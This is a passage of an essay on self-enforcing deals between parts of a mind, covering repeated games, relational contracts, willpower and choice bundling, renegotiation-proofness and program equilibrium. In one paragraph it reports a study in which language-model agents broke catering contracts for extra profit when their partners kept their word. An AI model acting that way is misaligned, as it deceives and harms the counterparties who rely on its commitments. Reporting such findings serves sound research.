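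The example is less damaging than it looks. If each further slice is worth less than the one before, a weighted sum favours sharing. Even if slices don't lose value this way, both parts might accept equal weights in advance. Suppose that each day the same effort produces either two slices for one part or one slice for the other, and that each part is equally likely to be the easier one to serve. Always serving the easier one gives each part an average of one slice a day, compared with three quarters of a slice if they take turns. But this gives each part a reason to exaggerate how easily it can be served, and a part that learns it will always be the harder one to serve has nothing more to gain from the deal.

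A procedure is incentive-compatible if each participant does best by acting on its true preferences. Voting between two options has this property, because a vote for the option a member likes less can only help that option win. Voting among three options does not, because a member whose favourite can't win may do better by voting for its second choice.

Cut-and-choose is a common example of a procedure that rewards honesty, but it does so only if the cutter doesn't know the chooser's tastes. Suppose a cake is half chocolate and half vanilla. The cutter likes both equally and the chooser wants only chocolate. An honest cutter would make two pieces of equal size. A cunning one would put 51 percent of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. The chooser would take the first piece, leaving the cutter with 74.5 percent of the cake. Parts of one mind probably know each other's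 tastes, so this weakness matters for them. The procedure still guarantees each party at least half of the cake by their own standards, whatever the other does, and nobody has to measure or report a utility.

Separate domains divide residual control by subject. If an ambitious part rules a person's weekdays and a sociable part rules the weekends, one of them still has the right to decide on an invitation that nobody foresaw. Neither gains by lying about its preferences, because neither has to report them. However, each ignores the other's interests. The sociable part may badly want one Tuesday evening and be willing to give up a Saturday for it, but Tuesday comes first, so the ambitious part would have to rely on a promise that it will get the Saturday.

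The parts can also rule out some options now and choose among the rest later. Hart and Moore (2004), in *Agreeing Now to Agree Later*, treat a contract as a list of outcomes and assume that the parties commit not to consider any outcome that isn't on it. Parts that can't predict how they will want to spend money might agree not to spend the person's last savings, and bargain over other spending later.

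The parts have reason to bargain over the procedure too, since the cutter in cut-and-choose may do better than the chooser, and some domains are worth more than others. They may agree on a procedure more easily than on any single outcome, because they don't yet know which cases will arise or whom the procedure will favour. Once a case arises, they do know, and a part that has just lost a vote or a draw is in the same position as John with a mushroom pizza on the table. The procedure helps only if that part accepts the result.

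## Repeated dealing as a substitute for a court

A part that has lost a vote or a draw may accept the result because it will need the other parts again. If John vetoes the anchovy tonight, he keeps his mushroom pizza, but David may stop giving way on later nights. A deal is self-enforcing if each party keeps it because it would lose more later by breaking it than it would gain now.

Suppose John and David share a pizza every week indefinitely and have agreed that neither will veto. If either breaks the deal, both go back to using their vetoes permanently. Let *d* be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of benefit next week.

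When John holds mushroom and the pizzeria offers anchovy, he loses 1 immediately by giving way. Doing so preserves the deal, which is worth an average of 0.5 a week to him. With a weekly discount factor of *d*, the deal's value from next week onward is 0.5*d* + 0.5*d*² + 0.5*d*³ + …, which equals 0.5*d*/(1 − *d*). John keeps to the deal if this sum is at least 1, so *d* must be at least 2/3. At a discount factor of 2/3, all the future weeks together are worth as much as two weeks today, which is just enough to offset his loss. The same calculation applies to David when he holds anchovy.

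In general, if a party loses *c* by giving way and the deal is worth *g* a round, the discount factor must be at least *c*/(*c* + *g*) for the deal to hold. This threshold also depends on when the parties have to choose. If the friends had to decide whether to use their vetoes before they saw the starting pizza, breaking the deal would save only 0.5 on average, and a discount factor of 1/2 would be enough.

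The discount factor reflects both patience and the chance of another round. If John values next week's pizza at 90 percent of tonight's, and there is a 75 percent chance that they will still be sharing, his discount factor is 0.675, just high enough for him to keep the deal. If the chance drops to 70 percent, he vetoes. The threshold depends on how long the punishment lasts, and would rise to about 0.81 if the friends forgave a breach after three weeks.

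Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because it was widely known among them before anyone published it. Roughly, if the players expect to keep meeting and care enough about the future, they can sustain any pattern of behaviour that gives each of them more, on average, than the others could hold them down to. Many patterns meet this condition, including some poor ones, and repetition alone doesn't determine which the players will follow. For example, John might always give way while David does so only three times in four, according to a lottery that both can see. John then gains just 0.25 a week, so he needs a discount factor of at least 0.8 to keep to this deal. The friends could also go on vetoing for ever, since neither gains by giving way alone.

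### Promises no court could check

Economists worked out much of this theory for employment, where a firm might promise a bonus for good work that no court could measure. They call such deals relational contracts. In 1987 Clive Bull showed that a firm's reputation among its own workers could make it keep these promises. Two years later, Bentley MacLeod and James Malcomson described the full set of self-enforcing agreements in a labour market. For such an agreement to hold, the firm and the worker must together be better off staying with each other than parting. The worker's risk of unemployment is one reason they might be.

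Halac (2012) explains in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* that the gain from continuing a relationship limits what either side can believably promise. Suppose a firm earns 2 a month from keeping a worker and has a monthly discount factor of 0.8. The future of the relationship is worth 8 to the firm, so the worker can trust it to pay a bonus of up to 8, but not one of 10.

Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, works out the best contracts under this limit. They often have the same terms in every period. If the firm can't observe effort directly, two levels of pay are enough. If only the worker knows how hard the job is on a given day, the best contract may call for the same inefficient effort on easy days and hard ones, because rewarding different efforts differently could require larger promises than the relationship can support.

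Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, notes that almost all real contracts combine repeated dealing with outside enforcement. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy showed in 1994 that better courts can make informal promises less safe. A firm has less to lose by breaking an informal deal if it could replace that deal with a good formal contract.

The same thing can happen to the pizza deal. Suppose that after a breach, each friend could eat with someone else, and that this was worth 0.3 a week more to him than going back to the vetoes. Breaking the deal would then cost him only 0.2 a week, and the threshold would rise from 2/3 to 5/6. If the fallback were worth at least 0.5 a week more than the vetoes, no amount of patience would save the deal. A good fallback therefore makes its owner harder to trust here, even though it protects an investor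 against hold-up.

A fallback also gives its owner a reason to lie. In Halac's model, an employer knows the value of her own fallback and the worker doesn't. If she sets the terms, she wants to understate that value so that the worker believes her promises, which she can then break. If the worker sets the terms, she wants to overstate it to get a larger share. The parts of one mind can't leave for new partners, so this should be less of a problem for them than for firms.

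Parties can also strengthen a weak deal by linking it to another. Suppose John and David have a discount factor of 0.6, so the future of the pizza deal is worth only 0.75, too little to justify giving up 1. They also watch a film each week, and each is equally likely to have to give way over it. Whoever gives way loses 0.2 and the other gains 1, so the film deal is worth 0.4 a week to each, or 0.6 over the future. If breaking either deal ends both, a friend who has to give way twice in one night gives up 1.2 to protect 1.35, so both deals hold.

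Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston made this argument in a 1990 study of firms that collude in several markets. They found that linking the markets helps when they differ but can add nothing when firms and markets are identical. Two pizza deals would double the future benefit, but they would also double the sacrifice on a bad night. The second deal would help only if the friends could arrange their turns so that nobody often lost both pizzas at once. If John always gave way on one pizza while David gave way on the other, the threshold would fall to 1/2.

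### Bargaining with later selves

George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who designed the first demonstrations of hyperbolic discounting, thinks people link their own choices in much this way. In his account, the parties are one person's successive selves. Each wants the later ones to be patient but wants an exception for itself.

Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward loses value quickly at first as the delay grows, and more slowly after that. The usual formula divides the reward by 1 + *kD*, where *D* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. *Choice bundling, unpacked* (Stein and Madden, 2021) gives an example in which *k* is 0.003 a day and someone can have $500 now or $1,000 in a year. The delayed $1,000 is worth about $477 to them today, so they take the $500.

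Now suppose the same choice will come up again in one year and in two years. The person can compare plans that cover all three choices.

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Take $500 every time | $895 |
| Wait for $1,000 every time | $1,024 |
| Take $500 now, then wait both other times | $1,047 |

Waiting every time is better than never waiting, because the later pairs of rewards lie on the flatter part of the curve. If rewards lost the same fraction of their value each year, linking the choices would make no difference. But the third plan is even better. A person who believes in it will take the $500 now, and in a year will have the same reason to make another exception.

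The person therefore waits only if taking the money now would make them less likely to wait later. With these numbers, waiting today must raise the chance of waiting on both later occasions by about 15 percentage points, assuming the person would otherwise wait on neither. *Willpower with and without effort* (Ainslie 2021) explains resolve in this way. People treat today's choice as a test case, and if they lapse, they lose the future patience they were counting on.

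John and David's deal differs from one between a person's successive selves because John and David are both present every week and can retaliate. Tomorrow's self can't punish today's self, which will be gone by then. Today's self has something to lose only because it cares about later rewards and treats its own behaviour as evidence about whether they will come.

Ainslie supports this with a thought experiment by his colleague John Monterosso. A smoker trying to quit craves a cigarette. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now, she has no reason to refuse the cigarette. If the angel tells her that she will never smoke again after today, one cigarette seems harmless. She has a reason to refuse only while her future smoking is undecided, so Ainslie concludes that the cigarette matters as a precedent.

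The bargain makes sense only if smoking today changes what she does later. If it is only a sign of what she will do, refusing the cigarette to get a better sign is like cooling a thermometer to bring down a fever.

### Lapses and lost confidence

Bénabou and Tirole's *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004) supplies such a cause. Its personal rules are promises to oneself, such as writing five pages a day or smoking only after meals. In the model, a person faces temptation twice, and each time can give in immediately or try to resist. If they try, they experience a craving and then either hold out or give up. In the main case, even a failed attempt is better than none.

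People in the model don't know how strong their will is. They find out during a craving, but afterwards they can't recall how strong the craving felt and have to judge their will by what they did. Someone who remembers a lapse may conclude that they are weak-willed and not try to resist next time.

Suppose a weak-willed person would gain 0.3 by giving up during the first craving. They will certainly give up during the second, because nothing comes after it, but trying and failing is worth 1 more to them than not trying. If they start with enough confidence, would definitely remember a lapse, and have a discount factor of 0.9, they would lose 0.9 by giving up now, because remembering the lapse would stop them from trying the second time. So they hold out. If they had only a one in four chance of remembering a lapse, the expected loss would be 0.225, and they would give up. Keeping a diary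 of lapses can therefore help by making them harder to forget.

Bénabou and Tirole considered treating willpower as an ordinary repeated game but saw two problems. The game would have infinitely many solutions, and a person who had lapsed could agree with themselves to start again. Their basic model has one solution, and a remembered lapse has a lasting effect on the person's self-image.

Such rules can also become too strict, so a bargain between a person's selves can hold and still be a bad one. A person who is afraid of looking weak to themselves may treat every small pleasure as a test, and Bénabou and Tirole explain miserliness and workaholism this way. They cite an experiment by Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson in which people chose the prize they would get if they won a lottery. About a quarter chose a luxury such as a massage over cash of equal or greater value, explaining that they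 would have spent the cash on something sensible, like rent.

### What happens when people see a series

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested the idea in 2001, in an experiment that Bénabou and Tirole describe. For each participant, they first found two sums of money whose ranking reversed with delay. The person preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but the larger sum in 16 days to the smaller one in 10. The researchers then offered the immediate choice again and said it would come up four more times, at ten-day intervals.

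| What participants learned | Share who switched to waiting |
|---|---|
| The choice would recur, and they could decide freely each time | 33 percent |
| The same, with a suggestion that today's choice was the best guide to later ones | 46 percent |
| Today's choice would settle all five | 84 percent |

The first two rows bear on self-enforcement, because nothing bound these participants later. The difference between the two rows was not statistically significant. Some of the switching in the first row may be noise, since Kirby and Guastello searched for sums at which each person was close to changing preference. The third row shows how much people gain from being able to commit, an ability that a self-enforcing deal has to replace.

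*The relationship between addiction and reward bundling* (Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues, 2011) used the same three conditions with 30 smokers and 30 non-smokers at the University of Cape Town. Participants made up to four paid choices, two weeks apart. Smokers waited more often when the researchers suggested or imposed the link between choices. Non-smokers did not, perhaps because they already thought of their choices as a series. The results are only suggestive because each condition had so few people.

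Larger studies support the idea that bundling choices makes people give more weight to delayed outcomes, but they are weaker evidence that people bargain with their future selves. Stein and Madden asked 252 people online to choose between a hypothetical $500 starting now and $1,000 starting later, with each total split into one, three or nine instalments. On average, people would wait up to 266 days for the larger sum to start when it came in one payment, 443 days when it came in three and 715 when it came in nine. In a study of 302 smokers, Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, found a stronger effect for losses than for gains. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, found that rats also tolerated longer delays when one press of a lever delivered sugar water three times. But in all these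 experiments one choice settled the whole series, so nobody had to keep a promise later.

When people stay free to choose later, expecting a series of choices can have the opposite effect and make them more likely to indulge now. Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, offered 80 students a free film rental. Of those who thought this was the only choice, 57.5 percent picked a lowbrow film over a highbrow one, compared with 80 percent of those who expected a similar choice the next week. In another experiment, women chose between a large cookie and plain fat-free yogurt. The cookie was picked by 47.5 percent of those making a single choice, 70 percent of those who expected to choose again, and 90 percent of those who knew they would get yogurt the next week.

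Khan and Dhar think that people excuse today's indulgence by expecting to behave better later, and that these expectations are too optimistic. When they asked women to predict which magazine they would choose the following week, 67 percent named a serious one. In a separate group that made the choice a week later, only 36 percent chose a serious one. Excusing indulgence this way corresponds to the third plan in the table above, in which the person takes the $500 now and means to be patient afterwards.

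These results are compatible with Ainslie's mechanism. The 90 percent who took the cookie when yogurt was certain to follow resemble the smoker whose angel promises her a future without cigarettes. But the results are evidence against the idea that people naturally see each choice as a precedent. Ainslie himself says that experiments with short series and small rewards have not produced dramatic effects. He also reports a study by Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann in which 200 people did long, boring tasks a week apart. Before the first task, they showed little awareness that their performance on it would change what they expected of themselves on the second. Ainslie replies that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably hadn't made a resolution to break.

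His better evidence comes from long-standing rules. Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath report no urge to smoke that day, despite strong urges at other times, and flight attendants report the same about flights. People who relapse after a long period of abstinence often suffer a sudden collapse of confidence. Both patterns fit a bargain that depends on what a person expects of themselves. The flight attendants' reports, at least, would also fit a simpler explanation, that cravings fade when there is no chance of satisfying them.

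### Where repetition fails

Suppose John and David know that they will share exactly ten pizzas, one a week. In the tenth week there are no later deals to protect, so whoever has to give way will veto. Both can foresee this, so keeping the deal in the ninth week brings no benefit in the tenth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier week. Not knowing when the sharing will end avoids the problem. Uncertainty about the other party can also avoid it, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model, where a weak-willed person may hold out on the first of two occasions to protect a belief that still matters on the second.

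Parties who will perform a contract only once have no later deal to lose by breaking it. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had AI agents based on language models negotiate catering contracts and then carry them out over several weeks of changing prices and spoiled stock. When their partners kept their word, the agents broke the contract for extra profit in 16 to 90 percent of episodes. They did so about as often when the contracts were easy to fulfil. Direct instructions or institutional incentives cut the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but the agents then earned significantly less.

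The prospect of another round also gives a part no reason to cooperate if it doesn't expect to be there. If John values next week's pizza at 95 percent of tonight's but has a 30 percent chance each week of losing his say, his discount factor is at most 0.665, just below the threshold. Even if David is perfectly patient, he can work out that John will veto, so the deal fails for both. In a person, a youthful ambition that is already fading has little reason to make sacrifices now for favours in ten years' time. Sometimes the deal itself causes the loss of influence. A sociable part that agrees to three years of hard work abroad may find that the person has few friends left to see when its turn comes.

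Hidden breaches weaken a deal in a similar way. If David notices only half of John's breaches, each breach puts only half as much at risk, and the threshold rises from 2/3 to 4/5. A resentful part that lets the person sit at a desk and learn nothing is harder to catch than one that vetoes pizza.

False alarms are another difficulty. If John may refuse anchovy when he feels sick, and David can't tell whether John is sick, David has to choose between accepting every excuse and sometimes punishing an honest one. In an earlier version of his work, Levin (2000) found that when one side judges performance privately, self-enforcing agreements risk breaking up even if both sides behave exactly as planned. After a break-up, firms and workers can look for new partners, but the parts of a mind have to stay together without a deal.

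The parts also share the damage when one punishes another. David and John each lose 0.5 a week if they go back to the vetoes, but David needs no extra motive to do so, because vetoing is his best response once John vetoes. Harsher punishments do require an extra motive. An ambitious part could threaten to answer every lazy evening with a sleepless night, but it would be just as tired the next day as the other parts, so they have reason to doubt the threat.

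Shared interests also reduce the temptation to break the deal. Suppose each friend counts a quarter of the other's gains and losses as his own. John still loses 1 directly when he gives way, but David's gain of 2 is worth 0.5 to him, so his net loss is only 0.5. The deal is now worth 0.625 a week to each friend, and the threshold falls from 2/3 to 4/9. If each counted half of the other's gains and losses, neither would lose anything on balance by giving way, and they could keep their deal without any threat.

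## Breaking a deal and renegotiating it

After a breach, John and David are supposed to veto each other's swaps forever. Neither would abandon this plan alone, because he would only lose by giving way while the other kept vetoing. But both would be better off if they agreed to forget the breach and start again, and nothing stops them from talking. If John expects them to renegotiate, the threat of permanent vetoes gives him little reason to keep his promise.

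### Two ways out of a deal

A party reneges when it breaks a deal against the other party's will, whereas parties renegotiate when they all agree to change it. A deal that is protected against one can still be vulnerable to the other.

Suppose two members of a committee toss a fair coin for an office that only one of them can have. The loser would like to renege, perhaps by refusing to move out. Renegotiation won't help the loser, because the winner will refuse any change that leaves the winner worse off. John is in the same position on a mushroom night. A veto would make him better off by 1 and David worse off by 2, so David won't release him from his promise. Whenever a deal leads to an efficient result, no change could benefit everyone, so the only risk is that someone will renege.

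With permanent vetoes it is the other way round. Neither friend can gain by dropping them alone, but both gain by dropping them together.

An enforcer may be good at stopping one party from breaking a deal but useless at stopping both from renegotiating it. A court can hold John to a promise that David wants him to keep. But courts normally act only when somebody sues, and nobody will sue over a penalty that both parties would rather forget. The fines in Maskin and Tirole's procedure had this weakness, since the parties would rather split the money than pay it to an outsider.

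### A threat that neither friend wants to carry out

The effect is clearest in the version of the pizza deal where the friends choose before they see the starting pizza. Each expects 0.5 a week if both keep the deal, while a friend who breaks it alone expects 1 and leaves the other with −0.5. Keeping the deal for ever is worth 0.5/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the discount factor. If breaking the deal leads to permanent vetoes, keeping it is worth at least as much as a single gain of 1 when *d* is at least 1/2.

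Once the breach has happened, though, each friend will get zero forever unless they start again, which would be worth at least 1 to each. If they make up the following week, the breaker has gained 0.5 and lost nothing. Since both can work this out beforehand, a deal they would always restart immediately gives neither a reason to keep it.

*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Ray, 2006) gives an example with two rounds. In the second round, the players can settle on an outcome worth 3 to each or one worth 1 to each, and neither player could gain by deviating alone from either outcome. In the first round, they would like an outcome worth 4 to each, but either could get 5 by cheating. Suppose they agree to choose the 3s after good behaviour and the 1s after cheating. Cheating then gains 1 now and loses 2 later, so players with a discount factor of at least 1/2 behave well. But if they can talk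 again before the second round, they will choose the 3s whatever has happened. Cheating then goes unpunished, so the best they can manage in the first round is 3 each, and the chance to renegotiate leaves both worse off.

Farrell and Maskin (*Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, 1989) and Bernheim and Ray (*Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, 1989) independently proposed the same test for whether a deal can survive renegotiation. A deal has many possible continuations, one for each history of kept and broken promises. Farrell and Maskin call a self-enforcing deal weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is worse for everyone than another. The pizza deal backed by permanent vetoes fails this test because, once the vetoes begin, both friends would rather go back to keeping their promises.

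### Letting the injured friend collect

A different punishment passes the test. After a breach, the breaker must keep his promise for one week while the other friend does not. Then both keep their promises again. If the breaker refuses, he still has to serve the week of punishment later.

A friend who breaks the deal gains 0.5 this week, but next week he gets −0.5 instead of 0.5. Losing 1 next week is as bad for him as losing *d* today, so he keeps the deal if *d* is at least 1/2. He must also be willing to accept the punishment. If he refuses it, he gets 0 this week instead of −0.5, but he faces the same punishment next week instead of returning to the full deal. He again gains 0.5 now and loses 1 a week later, so the threshold is the same. The other friend gets 1 during the punishment instead of 0.5, and so does not want to cancel it.

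At a discount factor of exactly 1/2, the continuations have these values.

| From this week on | Value to the breaker | Value to the other friend |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the deal | 1 | 1 |
| The breaker keeps it alone for a week, then both do | 0 | 1.5 |
| Both veto for ever | 0 | 0 |

Both punishments leave the breaker with 0, so they deter him equally well, but only the one-sided punishment gives somebody a reason to insist on it. In the week of the punishment, the punisher gets exactly what the breaker took the week before. So in a deal like this one, whenever a breach is worth deterring, the punisher gains by punishing it.

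The idea also works in the harder version of the deal, where the friends choose after seeing the pizza and a breach avoids the loss of a full unit. One week of punishment is then too little. Suppose instead that after John's breach, David keeps his veto until John has given way on one mushroom night. John loses 1 by giving way, but he returns to the full deal the following week. If *d* is at least 2/3, the same threshold as with permanent vetoes, returning is worth at least 1 to him, so he gains nothing by delaying. David won't let John off, because he can refuse to give up anchovy until John has given way.

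In *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), van Damme proved the general result that players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma need no more patience to cooperate when they can renegotiate than when they can't. Farrell and Maskin stress that this is unusual.

### Deals with no such punishment

For other games, Farrell and Maskin give a condition that very patient players must meet. For each player, there must be a way of playing that leaves that player with less than the deal gives them, however they respond, while the other gets at least as much as under the deal. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found and repaired a faulty step in the proof, so the condition stands.

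Some games have no such punishment. Farrell and Maskin describe a variant of stone, paper, scissors in which the winner gets 1 and both players get nothing if they choose the same thing. Two players who choose at random each win a third of the time. They could each average a half by taking turns to win, but if one stopped cooperating, the other could not gain by punishing them. The more predictably the punisher plays, the more easily the punished player can win, so the punished player can always do at least as well as the punisher. No deal better than random play therefore passes even the weak test. This game is an exception. Evans and Maskin (1989) show in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that almost every two-player game has an efficient deal that passes if the players are patient enough.

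More often, renegotiation limits how unequal a deal can be. If two identical firms collude by restricting output, each must get more than a ninth of the joint profit for the deal to survive. If they compete on price, each needs almost a third. A firm with a tiny share has little to lose, so the punishment must push its profit very low while its rival still earns at least the large share it had under the deal. It may therefore be hard to hold a subagent to a bad bargain, even if the subagent gains something from it and is very patient.

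### Disputes over the definition

Always vetoing also passes the weak test, because that plan has only one continuation and so can't have a better one. John and David therefore can't use the test to work out which deal to expect. The test also doesn't account for the fact that they might switch to a different deal.

Farrell and Maskin also propose a strong version, in which no continuation may be worse for everyone than something offered by any other deal that passes the weak test. This rules out permanent vetoes whenever the one-sided punishment would work. But in some games, including their model of price competition, no deal passes the strong test even if the firms are very patient. Farrell and Maskin acknowledge that the strong test may also be too demanding, because it can reject a deal by comparing it with a rival that the parties wouldn't believe in either. Bernheim and Ray instead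 keep a deal if it in turn beats every rival that beats it, either directly or through a chain of comparisons, though that argument may not satisfy parties who are being punished now.

David Pearce took nearly the opposite approach in 1987. He allowed a deal to include continuations that leave everyone worse off than other continuations would, provided that every alternative deal would also lead to something at least as bad at some point. A painful punishment is then believable if any replacement deal would eventually need one too. In 1988, Peter DeMarzo treated the original plan as a social norm that renegotiation could suspend but not abolish. Any party could insist on returning to the plan at any time, and far more deals survive under that assumption.

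These definitions differ in what they assume people believe after a broken promise, and the mathematics can't show which assumption is right. Ray doubts even the weak test, because players who accept a set of continuations for tomorrow may be able to use the differences between those continuations as rewards and penalties to sustain something better today. They would then abandon the original set.

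The results can also depend on details that seem trivial. For firms that compete on price and don't randomise, the weak test rules out every profitable deal if prices can vary continuously. *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies* (Andersson and Wengström, 2007) finds that the test rules out none of the relevant deals if prices move in discrete steps.

A more serious worry is the assumption that renegotiation is instant, costless and always successful. Suppose John and David forgive each other after a breach, but use their vetoes until they make up. If this takes one week, the breaker gains 0.5 now and loses 0.5 a week later, so anyone who discounts the future at all will still break the deal. If it takes two weeks, he loses 0.5*d* + 0.5*d*², which outweighs the gain once *d* is above about 0.62. A fairly short period of vetoes can therefore deter breaches almost as well as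 a permanent one, as long as the friends can't agree to skip it.

With three or more parties, some of them may also strike a new deal without the rest. Farrell and Maskin say that their results extend to larger groups but doubt that the definitions are still the right ones for them. This leaves a considerable gap in the theory for committees, where two members might agree to excuse each other at the expense of a third.

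### One person who can always start again

If the parties are one person's successive selves, the self who made the plan is gone, and so is any earlier self who broke it. Only the current self has to agree to a change, so reneging on the plan and renegotiating it become the same act.

Narayana Kocherlakota adapted the test to this case in *Reconsideration-proofness* (1996). As Nozawa (2015), in *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria*, sets out the definition, a plan must meet three conditions:

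- No self can gain by departing from the plan, given how later selves will respond.
- The plan is worth the same to whichever self is about to act, whatever earlier selves have done. Otherwise a self who faced a worse continuation would switch to the better one.
- No other plan that meets the first two conditions is worth more.

Such a plan can deter lapses, even though a lapse must leave every later self as well off as before, because the selves want different things. One of Kocherlakota's examples, simplified so that each self looks only one day ahead, could describe a drinker. Each day the person chooses an amount to drink between 0 and 1. Today's self enjoys today's drinking and minds tomorrow's twice as much. If each day's choice has no effect on later choices, every self drinks 1 and gets a payoff of 1 − 2 = −1.

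Now suppose the person's rule is to drink half of what they drank the day before. Someone who has been abstaining continues to abstain and gets 0. If they drink 1 today, they will drink 0.5 tomorrow, so today's self gets 1 − 2 × 0.5, which is also 0. Tomorrow's self drinks 0.5, expects 0.25 to follow, and gets 0 as well. Tomorrow's drink penalizes today's self for lapsing, but tomorrow's self enjoys it and is no worse off than if there had been no lapse, so it has no reason to abandon the rule.

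The rule gives a better payoff than −1, but a worse one than the 1 a self would get if it could drink today and forbid drinking tomorrow. The rule also makes lapsing pointless without making abstinence more attractive.

*Organizational Equilibrium with Capital* (Bassetto, Huo and Ríos-Rull, 2018) applies a related idea to saving. In its model, each self gives extra weight to the present, and any self may ignore the past and restart the plan. The plan must also be one that no self would gain by waiting for the next self to start. Suppose the yearly discount factor is 0.9, each self also halves the value of everything after the current year, and output rises with the square root of capital. The paper's formulas then imply that without any deal the person saves 29 percent of output every year. If the first self could bind the rest, it would save 29 percent itself and make all the others save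 45. Under the restartable plan, saving begins at no more than about 35 percent and climbs towards 43. If the starting rate were higher, the first self would gain by spending more now and leaving the next self to start the plan.

In the online appendix to a later version, *Institution Building without Commitment*, Bassetto and colleagues let each self continue, restart or hide the record of past behaviour. The condition against waiting stops a self from hiding a lapse, since hiding it would only let the next self start from the beginning.

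*Individual and Collective Time-Consistency* (Asheim, 1997) uses one general concept to cover both a person's planning and a group's renegotiation. If these are the same problem, a threat that hurts every party seems hardest to keep inside a mind, because the parts are always together and can reopen any deal immediately, while firms have to arrange a meeting. For example, if the ambitious part threatened the others with sleepless nights, all the parts, including the ambitious one, would probably agree to sleep instead.

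This argument works well against that kind of threat, but less well against the deals the threat was supposed to protect. The drinker's rule never makes a later self worse off. Ales and Sleet (2014), in *Revision proofness*, study games played by a dynasty of successive players, any number of whom may jointly revise the plan. A plan fails if it relies on reverting to something worse than an available alternative. In an important class of these games, however, many self-enforcing plans, and sometimes all of them, can survive if what follows a lapse is chosen carefully.

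The argument also assumes that the parts of a mind can call off a punishment by agreeing to, but some punishments don't depend on agreement. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a remembered lapse lowers a person's confidence in their own will, and they can't restore it just by deciding to start again. The sudden collapse that Ainslie describes after a long abstinence may be an example, since no part of the person can cancel it even though all of them would like to. Two managers, by contrast, might end a price war just by agreeing to. A threat that would hurt everyone involved is therefore harder to keep when the parties can undo the harm by consent, which firms can sometimes do more easily than minds.

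### When changing the deal helps

If the parties could ban renegotiation, every threat would be believable again, but the ban would also prevent changes that have nothing to do with escaping punishment.

Suppose John and David instruct the pizzeria to make every swap automatically and to ignore anything they say later. David then becomes allergic to anchovy, so its utility for him falls from 3 to 0. On mushroom nights, the pizzeria still replaces the mushroom pizza with anchovy, which now lowers each man's utility by 1. Averaged over both kinds of night, each loses 0.5 a week, as much as he originally gained from the deal. If they could renegotiate, they would cancel that swap. Both now want to exchange anchovy for pepperoni, so they no longer need a deal.

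The friends might try to allow changes to the deal only when circumstances have changed. A new allergy would qualify because it alters what the pizzas are worth, which a breach does not. But if a breach leads to permanent vetoes, both friends will want an excuse to end them, and neither will have a reason to question whether the other's new allergy is real. They could then use the exception to escape the punishment. A one-sided punishment avoids this because the friend who benefits from it will examine excuses closely, so the friends can remain free to renegotiate without weakening the deterrent.

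Even then, renegotiation is safest when a change in circumstances hurts both parties. If only David needed new terms, John could demand something in return for agreeing, and fear of being held up this way might discourage David from relying on the deal.

Renegotiation can also limit the damage when bargaining breaks down. Suppose two subagents have 10 to divide, and incompatible demands lead to a fight that leaves each with −3. *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) studies such conflicts between players who act through programs that can respond to each other's code. Under certain assumptions, each player prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least as far as its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. If the efficient outcomes are all the ways of dividing the 10, that payoff is 0. Both subagents can therefore count on avoiding the −3, but renegotiation doesn't guarantee either a share of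 the 10.

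## Binding by transparent code, resolve or joint construction

The punishments in a repeated deal work only if the parties expect to meet again and can't talk each other out of punishing. If the parties' own make-up kept them from breaking a deal, they wouldn't need punishments, and even a one-time deal could hold.

### Kinds of commitment device

A commitment device is anything that makes a party keep a commitment it might later want to drop. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) distinguishes devices that change an action's consequences from devices that remove the action. John could leave a deposit that he loses if he vetoes the anchovy, or he could tell the pizzeria to ignore his vetoes. He could give the pizzeria that instruction alone, whereas a legal contract takes effect only when every party agrees to it. A commitment can also be unconditional or depend on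 what others do.

The pizza deal depends most on whether the commitment is conditional. If John gives up his veto whatever David does, David does best by keeping his own veto, in which case David gains 1 on average and John loses 0.5. If John instead commits to keeping the deal only if David does too, David gets 0.5 by keeping it and nothing by breaking it, so he keeps it.

Dafoe and colleagues think conditional commitments are much harder for a party to make alone, probably because it has to bind itself to a more complex pattern of behaviour. One of their examples is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which US states pledge their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have done the same. If both friends promise to keep the deal only if the other does, their promises don't settle what happens, because both could keep the deal or both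 could break it without violating their promises. The states avoid this problem because each pledge depends on how many others have signed, which anyone can check.

### Promises written as programs

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) gives two players a similar way to check. Each player writes a program to act for them, and each program can read the other's code before acting. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Suppose John and David both submit a program that keeps the deal if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise breaks the deal. Both programs then keep the deal, and each player gets 0.5. If David submits anything else, John's program breaks the deal and David gets at most 0, so he has no reason to switch.

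Programs of this kind can sustain any result that the players could reach by choosing separately, perhaps at random, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold them down to. This resembles the folk theorem for repeated games, but it needs only one round and doesn't require patient players. It also has the same drawback of allowing many equilibria, including the lopsided deal in which John always gives way and David does so three times in four, and a pair of programs that always break the deal.

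Requiring identical text is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if David adds a comment to his program, John's program will defect against it, even though the comment doesn't change how David's program runs. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) therefore study programs that base their choice on what the other program will do. Their FairBot keeps the deal if it can prove that the other program will keep it, and otherwise breaks it.

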